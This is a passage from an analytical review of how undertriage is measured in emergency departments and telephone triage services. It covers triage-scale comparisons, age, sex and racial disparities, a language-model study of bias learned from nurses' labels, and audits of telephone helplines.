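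Admission and death are easier to count. Van Wegen and colleagues used both in a Dutch comparison of triage systems covering 696,518 visits. They found that the lowest urgency level contained 0.8% of hospital deaths under the ESI, 6.3% under the Manchester system and 12.4% under the Netherlands standard. They concluded that the ESI may carry less risk of undertriage.

Those percentages are shares of each scale's deaths, not the risk of dying for a patient in the lowest level, which was about 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.6% respectively. Nurses using the ESI also placed only 13% of patients in that level, compared with 29% and 39% for the other two scales, and a level with few patients will usually contain few deaths.

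Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van Wegen et al.*, redid the analysis with a higher cut-off, counting patients in the lower two of four levels as undertriaged. The figures below apply that cut-off to the original counts.

| | ESI | Manchester | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients placed in the two upper levels | 18% | 21% | 26% |
| Deaths in the emergency department: undertriaged | 11% | 6% | 4% |
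| Admissions to intensive, medium or coronary care: undertriaged | 40% | 34% | 28% |
| Later deaths in hospital: undertriaged | 38% | 40% | 45% |

The ESI now does worst for deaths in the department and for admissions to intensive, medium or coronary care, and best only for later deaths. Some of this is because the Netherlands standard was more cautious, putting more patients in its upper levels and so catching more of the sickest. But that can't explain why the order reverses for later deaths. The outcomes select different patients. Someone who dies within hours is often visibly dying on arrival, while someone who dies on a ward two weeks later may have arrived stable, and a longer wait might have made no difference to them.

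Only one hospital in the comparison used the ESI, so differences between the scales could also be differences between hospitals. The evidence doesn't establish that any of the three scales is safest. Mirhaghi makes the more modest point that even if the ESI were the best of them, an undertriage rate of 11% among patients who died in the department would be too high. The choice of outcome can determine which triage method appears best, much as label choice bias determines which patients a model ranks highly.

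### Are older patients undertriaged?

The Californian audit found a 34% lower risk of undertriage in patients aged 80 or over than in those aged 18 to 29. Earlier research had given the opposite impression. In *Accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index triage instrument*, Platts-Mills, Travers and colleagues (2010) reviewed a month of visits by 782 people aged 65 or over to one US department. Nurses had assigned level 1 to only 11 (42%) of the 26 patients who received an immediate lifesaving intervention, level 2 to nine and level 3 to six. An expert nurse who reviewed 50 of the triage decisions disagreed with 17 and thought 13 of those were too low.

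Grossmann and colleagues obtained a similar result for 519 patients of the same age. Level 1 identified 46% of those who needed a lifesaving intervention. Nearly a quarter of all patients (117) were undertriaged, mainly because nurses overlooked high-risk situations and misinterpreted vital signs.

Neither study included younger patients, so they show that nurses undertriage many older people, but not that they do so more often than with younger ones. In the Californian audit, which covered adults of all ages, nurses placed 39% of grade 1 patients at level 1, a slightly lower share than in either study. This comparison is rough, because the definitions of a lifesaving intervention differ and the two samples of older patients are tiny, but it gives no reason to think that nurses are more likely to miss older patients who belong at level 1.

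The 34% difference in California is also less impressive than it looks, because most of it depends on leaving out overtriaged visits. These made up 41% of visits by the youngest group and 17% by the oldest. The analysis compares undertriaged visits only with correctly triaged ones, which gives raw undertriage rates of 5.6% for the youngest group and 3.6% for the oldest. Adjusting for other factors barely changes the ratio between them, from 0.65 to 0.66. When overtriaged visits are included, the rates are 3.3% and 3.0%.

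*Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) reports the share of critically ill older patients whom nurses missed, which none of the rates above gives. It calculates this share and several other measures from 418,025 visits to a Boston hospital. A critical outcome meant death in the emergency department or hospital, or intensive care within 24 hours. The level 3 risks in the table are calculated from the study's counts and ratios.

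| | Aged 18–64 | Aged 80 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Share of critically ill patients assigned levels 3–5 | 14.0% | 11.1% |
| Critically ill patients assigned levels 3–5, per 100 visits | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Risk of a critical outcome at level 3 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Share of other patients assigned level 1 or 2 | 31% | 51% |

Nurses were a little less likely to miss a critically ill patient over 80 than a younger one. But a department will still find more missed cases per 100 older patients, because critical illness is more than three times as common in that group. An 80-year-old at level 3 is also in much more danger than a 40-year-old at level 3, although the scale rates them as equally urgent.

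This also explains the result from Brazil, where Hinson and colleagues found that patients aged 70 or over had 50% higher odds than patients under 30 of being undertriaged to level 3, and more than double the odds of being undertriaged to level 4 or 5. They calculated those odds among patients assigned to each level. If older patients at each level are sicker, more of them will turn out to have needed a more urgent level, even when nurses catch the same share of critically ill patients in both age groups.

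*Accuracy of Emergency Severity Index in Older Adults* (Kemp, Alakare and colleagues, 2022) directly compared patients aged 65 or over with younger patients in Finland. Among those who went to high-dependency or intensive care, the ESI identified 73% of the older patients and 62% of the younger ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it is in the same direction as in the Boston figures.

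Nurses in Boston had slightly higher sensitivity for the oldest patients, but they also assigned level 1 or 2 to half of the patients over 80 who had no critical outcome. The scale was therefore worse at separating sicker patients from less sick ones at that age. The vital signs and complaints that nurses rely on may be less informative in older patients. *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients* notes that vital signs can be normal in an older person with a serious disease, and that many older people come with a vague complaint such as weakness. Nickel and Bingisser write in *Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* that undertriage of older patients happens most often at decision point D, where the nurse checks the vital signs.

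The comparison could still be biased because doctors may not send very frail patients to intensive care, and some patients refuse it. In the Boston data, these patients count as critically ill only if they die in hospital. Nguyen found a similar loss of accuracy with age when looking at deaths alone, so decisions about intensive care probably don't fully explain it. Those decisions could still have left some undertriaged older patients out of the first row of the table.

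### Women and heart attacks

The finding that women are undertriaged less often than men is more robust. In California, 3.0% of women's visits were undertriaged, compared with 3.7% of men's, and the ratio hardly changes if overtriaged visits are excluded. In Brazil, where the standard was a physician's judgement, women had 19% lower odds than men of being placed at level 3 when they needed level 1 or 2.

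Mnatzaganian, Braitberg and colleagues (2016), in *Sex differences in in-hospital mortality following a first acute myocardial infarction*, followed 4,859 people diagnosed with a first heart attack at three hospitals in Victoria, Australia. Among patients over 50, nurses had ranked 47% of women below the two most urgent levels, compared with 33% of men. Across all ages, women waited an average of 63 minutes for a doctor, and men waited 43 minutes. Later, 61% of women went on to coronary or intensive care, compared with 72% of men.

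Both findings can be true. The Californian rate covers every illness and counts errors per visit, so it depends on how many women arrive critically ill as well as on how often nurses miss them. Heart disease shows how much the first factor can matter. Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, linked the records of 64,404 people who came to emergency departments in Western Australia with chest pain. Within 30 days, 9.2% of the men and 4.4% of the women had died or received a diagnosis of a heart attack or unstable angina. If nurses had missed 10% of those men and 15% of those women, undertriage per visit would still have been lower for women (0.7%) than for men (0.9%).

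Stewart and colleagues found that nurses gave women with chest pain less urgent triage levels than men overall, even after matching for age and other illnesses. But among 1,213 matched pairs who died or had a coronary diagnosis within 30 days, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Nurses had given 3.6% of these women and 2.3% of these men a level less urgent than 2. The numbers are too small to rule out a real gap, but any gap was far smaller than the one in Victoria.

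Differences in symptoms may explain part of the contrast. Everyone in the Western Australian study had chest pain, for which Australian guidelines recommend level 2 when the heart is the likely cause. In the Victorian study, 29% of women over 50 and 20% of men came in with other symptoms instead, such as breathlessness or an irregular heartbeat. Women whose heart attacks cause no chest pain are easier to undertriage, and studies limited to chest pain exclude them.

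Symptoms cannot account for the whole gap, though. Nurses ranked 47 in every 100 women over 50 too low, and at least 18 of those 47 must have had chest pain, even if nurses undertriaged every woman without it. The Victorian data date from 2008 to 2014, and practice may have improved since. The gap also does not extend to every emergency. Madsen, Choo and colleagues (2014), in *Lack of Gender Disparities in Emergency Department Triage of Acute Stroke Patients*, found no difference in triage between men and women with strokes.

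The remaining explanation is that women receive less treatment, which would make an audit based on treatment undercount their emergencies. If a nurse places a woman with a heart attack at level 3 and a doctor admits her to an ordinary ward, the Californian algorithm would class her as correctly triaged unless she receives one of the listed drugs or procedures. A man with the same illness and triage level would count as undertriaged if he went straight to have a blocked artery opened.

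The Victorian figures allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. Suppose an auditor counted as urgent only the patients who went to coronary care, intensive care or the operating theatre, which was 60% of women over 50 and 71% of men. Of every 100 women, 47 were undertriaged, compared with 33 of every 100 men. If the shares going to those units were the same at every triage level, the auditor would find 28 of the 47 women and 23 of the 33 men. The gap would shrink from 14 to 5, but women would still appear to be undertriaged more often. It would disappear only if about half of the undertriaged women had gone to those units while the men's share stayed at 71%. Missing treatment could therefore hide much of a real gap, but it would have to be more unequal than the overall Victorian figures to make women look better off than men.

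Following patients after they leave can find some of these cases. In Western Australia, doctors sent 28,087 people with chest pain home from the emergency department, and 117 of them died or had a coronary diagnosis within 30 days. Not all were ill enough at the first visit to need urgent care, but an audit of treatment during that visit alone would have missed any who were.

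## Comparing decisions on similar patients

Some researchers pair patients from different groups who looked equally ill on arrival and check whether nurses gave them the same triage level. Unlike in audits of later treatment and illness, the researchers don't need to know which patients were truly urgent.

Suppose two 58-year-old women arrive with chest pain, a heart rate of 90 and a history of diabetes, and the White woman gets level 2 while the Black woman gets level 3. One pair shows little, because nurses often disagree about the same patient. But if White patients get the more urgent level in far more pairs than Black patients do, something other than the recorded details is probably affecting the decisions.

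Hospital records rarely contain two patients who match exactly, so researchers often match on a summary score. Coggan, Bischops and colleagues did this for 339,400 visits to a children's emergency department in Boston in *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*. They used everything a nurse could have known at triage to estimate how likely each child was to be Black rather than White. They then paired Black and White children with nearly equal estimates, which makes the recorded details similar on average across the two groups. They did the same for Hispanic children.

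| Odds ratio, compared with matched White children | Black children | Hispanic children |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned level 2 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Assigned level 3 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Assigned level 4 | 2.21 | 2.03 |
| Admitted, among those at level 2 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Admitted, among those at level 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

If nurses assign 25% of White children to level 2, an odds ratio of 0.70 means they assign about 19% of similar Black children to that level. There was no clear gap at level 1, where the emergency is usually obvious.

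### Undertriage of one group or overtriage of another

Matching can show that nurses treat two groups differently, but not which group they rank wrongly. Researchers can partly check this by comparing each nurse's decision with the level the ESI handbook's rules would give.

A nurse can rate a patient as less or more urgent than the handbook's rules indicate. Assigning level 3 when the rules call for level 2 looks like undertriage. A nurse who assigns level 2 when the rules call for level 3 may have noticed a danger the rules don't cover, or may just have been cautious.

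Suppose nurses raise White patients above the handbook's level more often than they raise similar Black patients. They may be undertriaging Black patients by not extending the same caution to them, or they may be overtriaging some White patients and ranking Black patients correctly. In the invented example below, the rules rate 1,000 White and 1,000 Black patients level 3, but 100 in each group are urgent.

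| White patients, Black patients | If Black patients are undertriaged | If White patients are overtriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Raised to level 2 by nurses | 200, 140 | 200, 140 |
| Urgent patients among those raised | 80, 56 | 56, 56 |
| Urgent patients left at level 3 | 20, 44 | 44, 44 |

The triage levels are identical in both columns, so matching on them cannot show which explanation is correct. If Black patients are undertriaged, nurses should raise more of them. If White patients are overtriaged, nurses should instead raise fewer White patients, because raising 60 more Black patients would lengthen the urgent queue without catching any more emergencies.

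A developer training a model on these records faces the same choice. The model could be trained to predict the level that nurses would give a similar White patient. That would help if Black patients are undertriaged, but if White patients are overtriaged, it would extend the overtriage to everyone. Training on the handbook's levels would treat both groups alike in either case, but it would leave all 200 urgent patients at level 3. A health outcome is a better target if it reflects need equally well in both groups, which is often doubtful.

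### Patients whom staff moved later

One way to look for undertriage is to count the patients staff had to move to a more urgent area. Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints*, did this for 297,355 adult visits to Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston between 2016 and 2019. Nurses there followed the hospital's own guidelines to send patients to low-, medium- or high-acuity areas.

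The study used regression rather than matching. It adjusted for age, sex, arrival by ambulance and whether the patient was eventually admitted, but not for vital signs. The odds ratios in the table compare Black and Hispanic patients, in that order, with White patients.

| Complaint | Sent to the high-acuity area at first | Started in a lower area, among those who ended in the high-acuity area |
|---|---|---|
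| All | 0.76, 0.87 | 1.47, 1.27 |
| Chest pain | 0.77, 0.88 | 1.68, 1.08 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.79, 0.84 | 1.30, 1.54 |
| Any pain | 0.83, 0.89 | 1.47, 1.11 |
| Fever | 1.08, 1.00 | 1.15, 1.34 |

For complaints that depend on the patient's own account, nurses were less likely to send Black and Hispanic patients to the high-acuity area at first. There was no such gap for fever or low blood pressure, which are defined by a number. Protocols sent every patient with a suspected stroke or major heart attack to the high-acuity area, so no gap was possible for those conditions. Peitzman and colleagues list possible reasons for the pattern, including differences in how patients describe symptoms, stoicism, access to interpreters and bias.

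The evidence on later moves is less clear for individual complaints. The estimate for Black patients with fever ranges from 0.49 to 2.70, so there may be no gap, or one larger than the gap for chest pain. Several of the other estimates could also be due to chance.

Peitzman and colleagues conclude that nurses underestimated the needs of Black and Hispanic patients. They may well be right, but overtriage of White patients could produce similar figures. In the right-hand column of the invented example, suppose staff later move every urgent patient left at level 3 up to the high-acuity area and move nobody down. Then 44 of the 244 White patients who end up in that area started lower, compared with 44 of the 184 Black patients. The odds ratio is 1.43, although nurses missed the same number of emergencies in each group, because the 244 includes more White patients who never needed the high-acuity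 area.

The amount of work doctors do after triage can also indicate undertriage. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,829 visits to seven hospitals. Black and Hispanic patients tended to get less urgent levels than White patients, but doctors gave them more intensive evaluations for the same main symptoms. This suggests they were undertriaged, since the doctors apparently found more to investigate than the triage levels implied. In other US records, however, doctors did slightly more work for White patients with chest pain, even after adjustment for triage level.

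The admission figures from the Boston children's hospital fit neither explanation easily. If nurses required Black children to be sicker before assigning them to level 2, doctors should admit Black children at that level more often than White children. But doctors admitted them less often. Coggan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that doctors underrated the same children that the nurses underrated. It's also possible that the Black children were less ill in ways that the records don't show, in which case some of the lower triage levels were correct. Admission figures can't show which explanation is right, because admission is another decision by staff who may share the nurses' mistakes.

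### What nurses saw but did not record

Matching balances only what is in the record. A nurse may notice that a patient is pale and sweating, or is laughing at a video, without writing it down. If such signs differ between groups, their effect on triage decisions will look like an effect of race or sex in a matched comparison.

Adjusting for differences between patients removes much of the raw gap in the Massachusetts General data. Nurses sent 19% of White patients, 11.7% of Black patients and 10.6% of Hispanic patients to the high-acuity area. Relative to White patients, the raw odds ratios are about 0.56 for Black patients and 0.51 for Hispanic patients, and they rise to 0.76 and 0.87 after adjustment. White patients were much older on average, which accounts for some of the change. Adjusting for more detailed records might shrink the gap further.

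A rough calculation shows how large a difference missing from the data would have to be to explain the gap. An odds ratio of 0.76 corresponds to nurses sending 19% of White patients and about 15% of similar Black patients to the high-acuity area. Suppose they send 60% of visibly pale, sweating patients and 10% of everyone else. Pallor and sweating could then explain the whole gap if 18% of White patients and 10% of Black patients had them. That is a big difference between people of the same age with the same complaint, though several smaller differences could add up to it.

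Missing information can also hide undertriage. People who rarely see a doctor look healthier in their medical records than they are, so a researcher would match them with healthier people. Giving both patients the same triage level would then look fair, even though the sicker patient needed a more urgent level.

Some of the children's results suggest that the groups differed in who came to the hospital. Among families living closest to it, doctors were more likely to admit Black children than matched White children (odds ratio 1.40). Among those living furthest away, they were less likely to (0.70). A general tendency to underrate Black children would not reverse with distance. Families who travel a long way may have different reasons for coming, such as a referral to a specialist, and the records may capture those reasons poorly.

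### The same case with a different patient

An experiment can remove these hidden differences by showing clinicians the same case and changing only the patient's appearance. In *Do emergency medicine health care workers rate triage level of chest pain*, Coisy, Olivier and colleagues sent emergency staff a written case of chest pain with a photograph chosen at random from a set of eight. The 1,563 respondents included doctors and nurses.

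They gave one of the two most urgent levels to 62% of the men pictured and 49% of the women. The share was 58% for White patients and 47% for Black patients. It was 61% for patients of North African appearance and 55% for those of southeast Asian appearance, neither clearly different from the share for White patients.

Because the photographs were assigned at random, appearance very probably caused the gaps. It is harder to say whether the gap between men and women was a mistake. The Western Australian records showed that men with chest pain are more likely than women to be having a heart attack, so a clinician might reasonably give some weight to sex. That still wouldn't justify making a woman with a heart attack wait. Judging a photograph and a written case is also very different from assessing a real patient, whom a nurse can question and examine.

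Filmed cases allow a closer comparison of decisions on similar patients. In *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities by Race* (2026), 191 nurses from five US departments watched four cases, each filmed with a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor. Each nurse saw only one version of each case, and the ESI handbook supplied the correct triage level. Nurses undertriaged 18% of the White patients, 22% of the Black patients and 24% of the Hispanic patients.

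Those differences could easily be due to chance. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 68% higher for Hispanic than for White patients, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio started at 1.002, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The estimate for Black patients was 53% higher and not statistically significant. Only 24% of the nurses invited took part. With just twelve films, a difference in how convincingly one actor played pain could also look like an effect of ethnicity. The study is too small to show much alone, although its estimates point in the same direction as the hospital records.

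### Training a model to copy nurses

Some developers train models to predict the triage level. *Interpretable Deep Learning System for Identifying Critical Patients* describes earlier work that did this for the Korean triage scale. This target is convenient because nurses assign a level to almost every patient. But *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* warns that the levels in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of Boston hospital records, are nurses' first assessments and prone to mistakes.

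Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual LLM Framework for Detecting Human Biases*, used this kind of imitation to study the nurses. They trained a language model, Mistral NeMo, on half of 144,888 adult visits to Bordeaux University Hospital in France to predict the triage level the nurse assigned. A separate language model rewrote the other half, changing the recorded sex and words such as "he" or "wife" but not the clinical details. The team excluded cases such as pregnancy, where the switch would make no sense. They then used the trained model to triage both versions of each record, and repeated the process with 76,432 visits from MIMIC-IV.

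| Effect of switching the patient's sex | Bordeaux | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted level changed | 8.4% | 28.2% |
| Man rewritten as a woman: less urgent, more urgent | 4.9%, 3.6% | 14.8%, 12.8% |
| Woman rewritten as a man: less urgent, more urgent | 3.8%, 4.6% | 13.3%, 15.7% |
| Net shift towards a less urgent level for the female version | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

The Boston figure in the last row is calculated from the study's other results. The study's abstract gives 2.1% for Bordeaux, but that figure counts the same contrast twice because it adds the shifts from both directions of the switch.

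In Bordeaux, switching the patient's sex changed the triage level for about one patient in 12, but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a net disadvantage for women of only about one in 90. An average could therefore make the model look almost neutral even though sex affected many individual decisions. The Californian audit found that nurses undertriaged women less often than men, but this doesn't contradict the Bordeaux result because the audit compared different patients with different illnesses.

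The model's bias could have come from the general text on which Mistral NeMo was first trained. To check, Guerra-Adames and colleagues trained a smaller model from scratch on the Bordeaux records alone. It showed a similar imbalance on one measure and a weaker one on another, so the hospital records probably account for much of the effect. The imbalance was also concentrated in records from female nurses and close to zero in those from male ones, which would be odd if it came only from general text. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tests the separate question of whether a general language model shows bias without being trained to copy nurses.

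Nurses' bias can also enter a model through an input. When Coggan and colleagues trained a model to predict children's admissions, it relied heavily on the nurse's triage level, and a non-urgent level lowered the predicted chance of admission more for Black and Hispanic children than for White children.

When Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained the Boston model on records without the sex field or any gendered words, the average gap between men's and women's predicted levels fell from 0.033 of a level to almost zero, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly. They didn't repeat this in Bordeaux. They also suggest asking clinicians to triage the original and switched notes without knowing the patient's sex, which would show whether the model's shifts match human judgement.

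Even that test would depend on what the nurses wrote down. The notes don't record tone of voice, visible distress or agitation, so the model can't reproduce any bias in how nurses respond to those signs. If a nurse doubted a woman's account of her pain and wrote only "abdominal pain", changing "she" to "he" would not restore the missing details.

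## Auditing telephone triage

Telephone triage services usually record their calls, so researchers can hear the tone, hesitation and wording that a triage note leaves out. But they often don't know what happened to callers who stayed at home. To address this, researchers have phoned in with invented cases whose correct triage decision they already know, asked doctors to judge recordings of real calls, and searched ambulance and hospital records for callers who soon needed more help than they got.

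### Scripted cases with one answer changed

A simulated caller is a trained actor who phones a triage service with a scripted case without revealing that the call is a test. Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, used simulated callers to test 17 out-of-hours centres in the Netherlands. The callers presented each of seven cases three times to every centre over a year, making 357 calls in total, and none of the centres noticed the test.

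Six of the cases formed three pairs, and the two cases in each pair differed only in the answer to one question. In one pair, a parent rings because a five-year-old has just vomited, and asks whether to give him paracetamol. If the call handler asks about a recent head injury, one parent says no, while the other remembers that the boy fell that afternoon and has a swelling on the back of his head. The first child can stay at home, but the second needs to see a doctor that evening.

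| Problem | Answer that made it urgent | Right advice, harmless version | Right advice, urgent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Irregular use of antimalarial drugs | 94% | 22% |
| Child who has vomited | Head injury a few hours earlier | 96% | 2% |

The unpaired case was a child with a fever who could stay at home, and call handlers got it right every time. Overall, they chose the right level of care in 58% of calls, underestimated the urgency in 41% and overestimated it in 1%.

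The score of 58% is only one percentage point higher than call handlers would have achieved by advising every caller to stay at home, because four of the seven cases needed only self-care advice. Call handlers told the caller to come in on only 17 of the 153 calls that required it, a sensitivity of 11%. (The percentages for individual cases imply about 13 calls, not 17.) The researchers could find no clinical reason for the decision in seven of the 17 calls.

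The correct outcomes in the harmless versions are therefore weak evidence of safe triage. On average, call handlers asked 21% of the questions that a panel of GPs considered necessary. A parent whose child had not hit his head could get the right advice from a call handler who never asked about a head injury and would have given the same advice if there had been one. An auditor who checked only outcomes would count that call as a success.

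Asking more questions did not solve the problem. Staff at one centre asked 42% of the required questions, twice the average, but chose the right level of care in only 52% of calls. Some call handlers heard the decisive answer and misjudged it. One told the caller with the nosebleed and bruises that "there might be something wrong with your blood", and advised seeing a doctor the following week. GPs rang back six of the callers with fever who had mentioned taking Malarone, an antimalarial drug, and advised four of them to look after themselves at home.

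The 41% doesn't estimate how often these centres undertriaged real callers, because three of the seven cases were urgent problems that sounded harmless, and the actors withheld the decisive fact until asked. Many real parents would mention a head injury straight away. The researchers had also updated the national protocols for the study, so call handlers may have been working from a different list of required questions. But none of this explains why call handlers mostly didn't tell the two versions of a case apart and gave nearly the same advice for both.

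### Doctors rating recorded calls

Recordings of real calls contain a realistic mix of problems, but someone has to decide afterwards which calls were handled wrongly. Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, asked 24 physicians to rate 1,294 recorded calls to two Danish out-of-hours services. In central Denmark, GPs answered the phone. In Copenhagen, callers reached either a nurse, who had to follow decision-support software, or a physician, who was usually not a GP. The researchers masked anything in the recordings that revealed who was answering, and each call was rated by one physician.

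| | GPs | Nurses | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe undertriage | 7.3% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| All undertriage, including mild | 17.8% | 10.3% | 17.8% |
| Moderate or severe overtriage | 4.3% | 9.1% | 8.2% |
| Poor at asking the essential questions | 36% | 28% | 44% |
| Average length of call | 2 min 57 s | 4 min 44 s | 4 min 1 s |

Graversen and colleagues treat the first row as the clinically relevant rate. Including mild cases more than doubles that rate for every group. Many calls in the first row were rated as moderate undertriage, which on this scale means the rater thought severe consequences were unlikely.

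Nurses undertriaged half as often as GPs and overtriaged twice as often, as would happen if they used a lower cut-off for urgency. They may also have had better information, since the raters thought nurses were better at asking the essential questions. Nurses also undertriaged less than the other physicians and overtriaged about as much, but the difference in undertriage could be due to chance. The groups also served different regions, so their callers may have differed.

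The GP raters scored calls handled by GPs slightly more favourably, and the Copenhagen physicians did the same for calls handled by physicians. The panel included no nurses, so nurses could not benefit from this bias, which makes their low undertriage rate more convincing. The study excluded frequent callers, callers who were not with the patient and calls where language was a problem. Those calls are probably harder to triage, so the rates for all callers may be higher.

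Having only one rating per call matters because experts do not always agree. In *Limited reliability of experts' assessment of telephone triage in primary care patients* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020), 15 experienced Dutch GPs listened to 135 calls about chest discomfort or similar symptoms. In 15 of these calls, the service had missed an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, such as a heart attack). Without knowing which calls these were, the GPs rated the triage as unsafe in 73% of their assessments of the missed cases and 22.5% of their assessments of the others.

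As a group, the experts could hear a difference, but they agreed poorly about individual calls. Their intraclass correlation was 0.16, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means that one expert's rating gives no clue to another's. One expert's opinion is therefore weak evidence about a single call.

Comparisons between large groups of calls are more reliable because random disagreements partly cancel out, but they don't cancel out in the undertriage rate itself. If raters wrongly flag 3% of well-handled calls, a service that never undertriages will appear to have a rate of 3%, close to the Danish nurses' rate. However, the Danish raters used a more detailed scale that had shown satisfactory agreement in earlier testing.

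The Dutch ratings also give reason for caution about investigations that start from a bad outcome. Dutch law requires a service to analyse the causes of every serious adverse event, and the investigators know how the call ended. When experts assessed missed cases without knowing the outcome, more than a quarter of their assessments were that the call had been handled safely. They also found fault with many ordinary calls, so a fault in a call that ended badly didn't necessarily cause the outcome.

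### Following callers into hospital records

Record linkage means joining call records to later ambulance and hospital records to find patients whom call handlers undertriaged. Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017), in *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, did this for Copenhagen's medical helpline, which received 937,056 calls in 2014. They classed a call as potentially undertriaged if it met all of these criteria:

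- The call handler did not offer a home visit, an appointment at an emergency department or admission to hospital.
- The caller then used the emergency number to ask for an ambulance within two hours of the first contact.
- The patient went to hospital by ambulance and was admitted.

There were 939 such calls. The researchers excluded 612 that concerned psychiatric problems, febrile seizures in children or something unrelated to the original complaint, leaving 327. They give the rate as 0.04% of all calls (0.035% before rounding).

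Most of the 937,056 calls could not have met the first criterion, because the helpline had already offered the patient a visit, an appointment or a hospital bed. Call handlers directed about 40% of callers, or roughly 375,000, to self-care or their own GP. Among these callers, the rate is 0.09%, or about one call in 1,150. Without the exclusions, it would be 0.25%.

It is also not entirely clear what period the 327 calls cover. The abstract gives a study period of six and a half weeks, but the total number of calls is for the whole year. The methods section applies the shorter period only to the choice of recordings, so the 327 calls probably come from the full year too. If they came from those weeks alone, the rate among calls sent to self-care or a GP would be about 0.7%.

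Even the corrected rate depends on narrow criteria, which exclude patients who waited three hours before calling an ambulance, took a taxi to hospital or died at home. But handlers may have managed some of the 327 calls well. One told the mother of a child with laryngitis to ring for an ambulance if the child got worse or she felt unable to cope. That is good advice, but if she follows it within two hours, the first call counts as a potential case of undertriage.

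*Factors associated with undertriage* (Inokuchi, Jin and colleagues, 2021) used records from a private service in Tokyo that sends doctors to people whom telephone nurses judge to need a hospital within one hour or six hours. A doctor therefore assessed every patient in the study. The visiting doctors decided that 263 of the 19,759 patients (1.3%) needed an ambulance. The study's main figure is 2.4% because it excludes 9,017 patients whom the doctors thought could manage with over-the-counter medicine.

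A home visit avoids the problem of selective labels only for callers who get one. Doctors did not visit callers whom the nurses told to stay at home, so the study could not detect what may have been the most dangerous mistakes. Nobody checked the doctors' decisions against hospital diagnoses, and some patients may have got worse before the doctor arrived.

A larger English study linked calls to the whole range of later hospital care. People who ring NHS 111, the urgent care line, first speak to someone without clinical training who follows a computer program. About half are then passed to a clinician, usually a nurse, who rings back and triages them again. Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, followed 98,946 calls that went through both steps. They looked for patients who the clinician thought could wait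 more than six hours, but who within 24 hours were admitted to hospital or ranked as very urgent by an emergency department.

The strongest predictor of undertriage was which clinician took the call. After adjustment for the patient's age, sex, symptom and other factors, the odds of undertriage among admitted patients differed about 16-fold across the middle 95% of clinicians. Calls of under five minutes had 66% higher odds than those of 10 to 15 minutes, and calls between midnight and 6 am had 71% higher odds than the study's reference period. A short call could cause undertriage, or it could just mean that the problem sounded simple.

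Sexton and colleagues conclude that clinicians were more accurate than the staff who took the first call. When clinicians said a patient needed care within two hours, 46% of patients went to an emergency department, compared with 21% when the first call handlers said so. But patients heard the clinician's advice last and presumably acted on it, which may explain some of the clinicians' apparent accuracy.

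### Why published rates run from 0.04% to 41%

The choice of denominator alone can change a rate more than thirtyfold. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* covers 40,261 people who contacted NHS 111, of whom 1,200 died or needed organ support within 30 days. NHS 111 had advised 310 of those 1,200 to look after themselves or seek non-urgent care. The table gives several possible rates for this study and two others.

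| Standard for undertriage | Cases | Share of all calls | Share of calls given less urgent advice | Share of urgent patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected COVID-19: death or organ support within 30 days | 310 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 26% |
| Sexton and colleagues: very urgent on arrival at an emergency department | 493 | 0.5% | – | 16% |
| Sexton and colleagues: admission within 24 hours | 1,477 | 1.5% | – | 19% |
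| Gamst-Jensen and colleagues: ambulance within two hours, then admission | 327 | 0.035% | 0.09% | – |

A health service could truthfully report that it undertriaged 0.8% of its callers with suspected COVID-19, or that it undertriaged a quarter of those who became critically ill. The share of urgent patients who were undertriaged matters most to someone who is seriously ill. Gamst-Jensen and colleagues could not calculate this share because they did not count the urgent patients whom the helpline had triaged correctly.

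Case mix is the main reason for the 41% at the other end of the range. In the Dutch test, 43% of the calls were urgent, and call handlers missed 89% of those. If only 5% of the calls had been urgent and the call handlers had missed the same share of them, the undertriage rate would have been about 4%.

The reference standard can matter as much. In *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium*, Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues (2021) listened again to 202 calls and decided that operators had undertriaged 22 (11%). They also asked GPs on duty to assess 250 patients whom the same phone line had sent to them. The GPs thought only two (0.8%) should have gone to a higher level of care. The GPs saw different patients from those in the 202 calls, and would not have seen people already on their way to hospital by ambulance, but the change of judge and method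 clearly contributed to the difference.

The length of follow-up matters too. Some of the 310 patients with suspected COVID-19 may have been only mildly ill when they called and become critically ill a week later. Advising them to stay at home could have been reasonable at the time, although it counts as an error in the table. Reviewers of AI triage tools have had the same difficulty. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest may reflect a stricter definition.

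Nothing in the figures of 0.04% and 41% shows that Copenhagen's helpline was a thousand times safer than the Dutch centres.

### Vague, minimised and unusual symptoms

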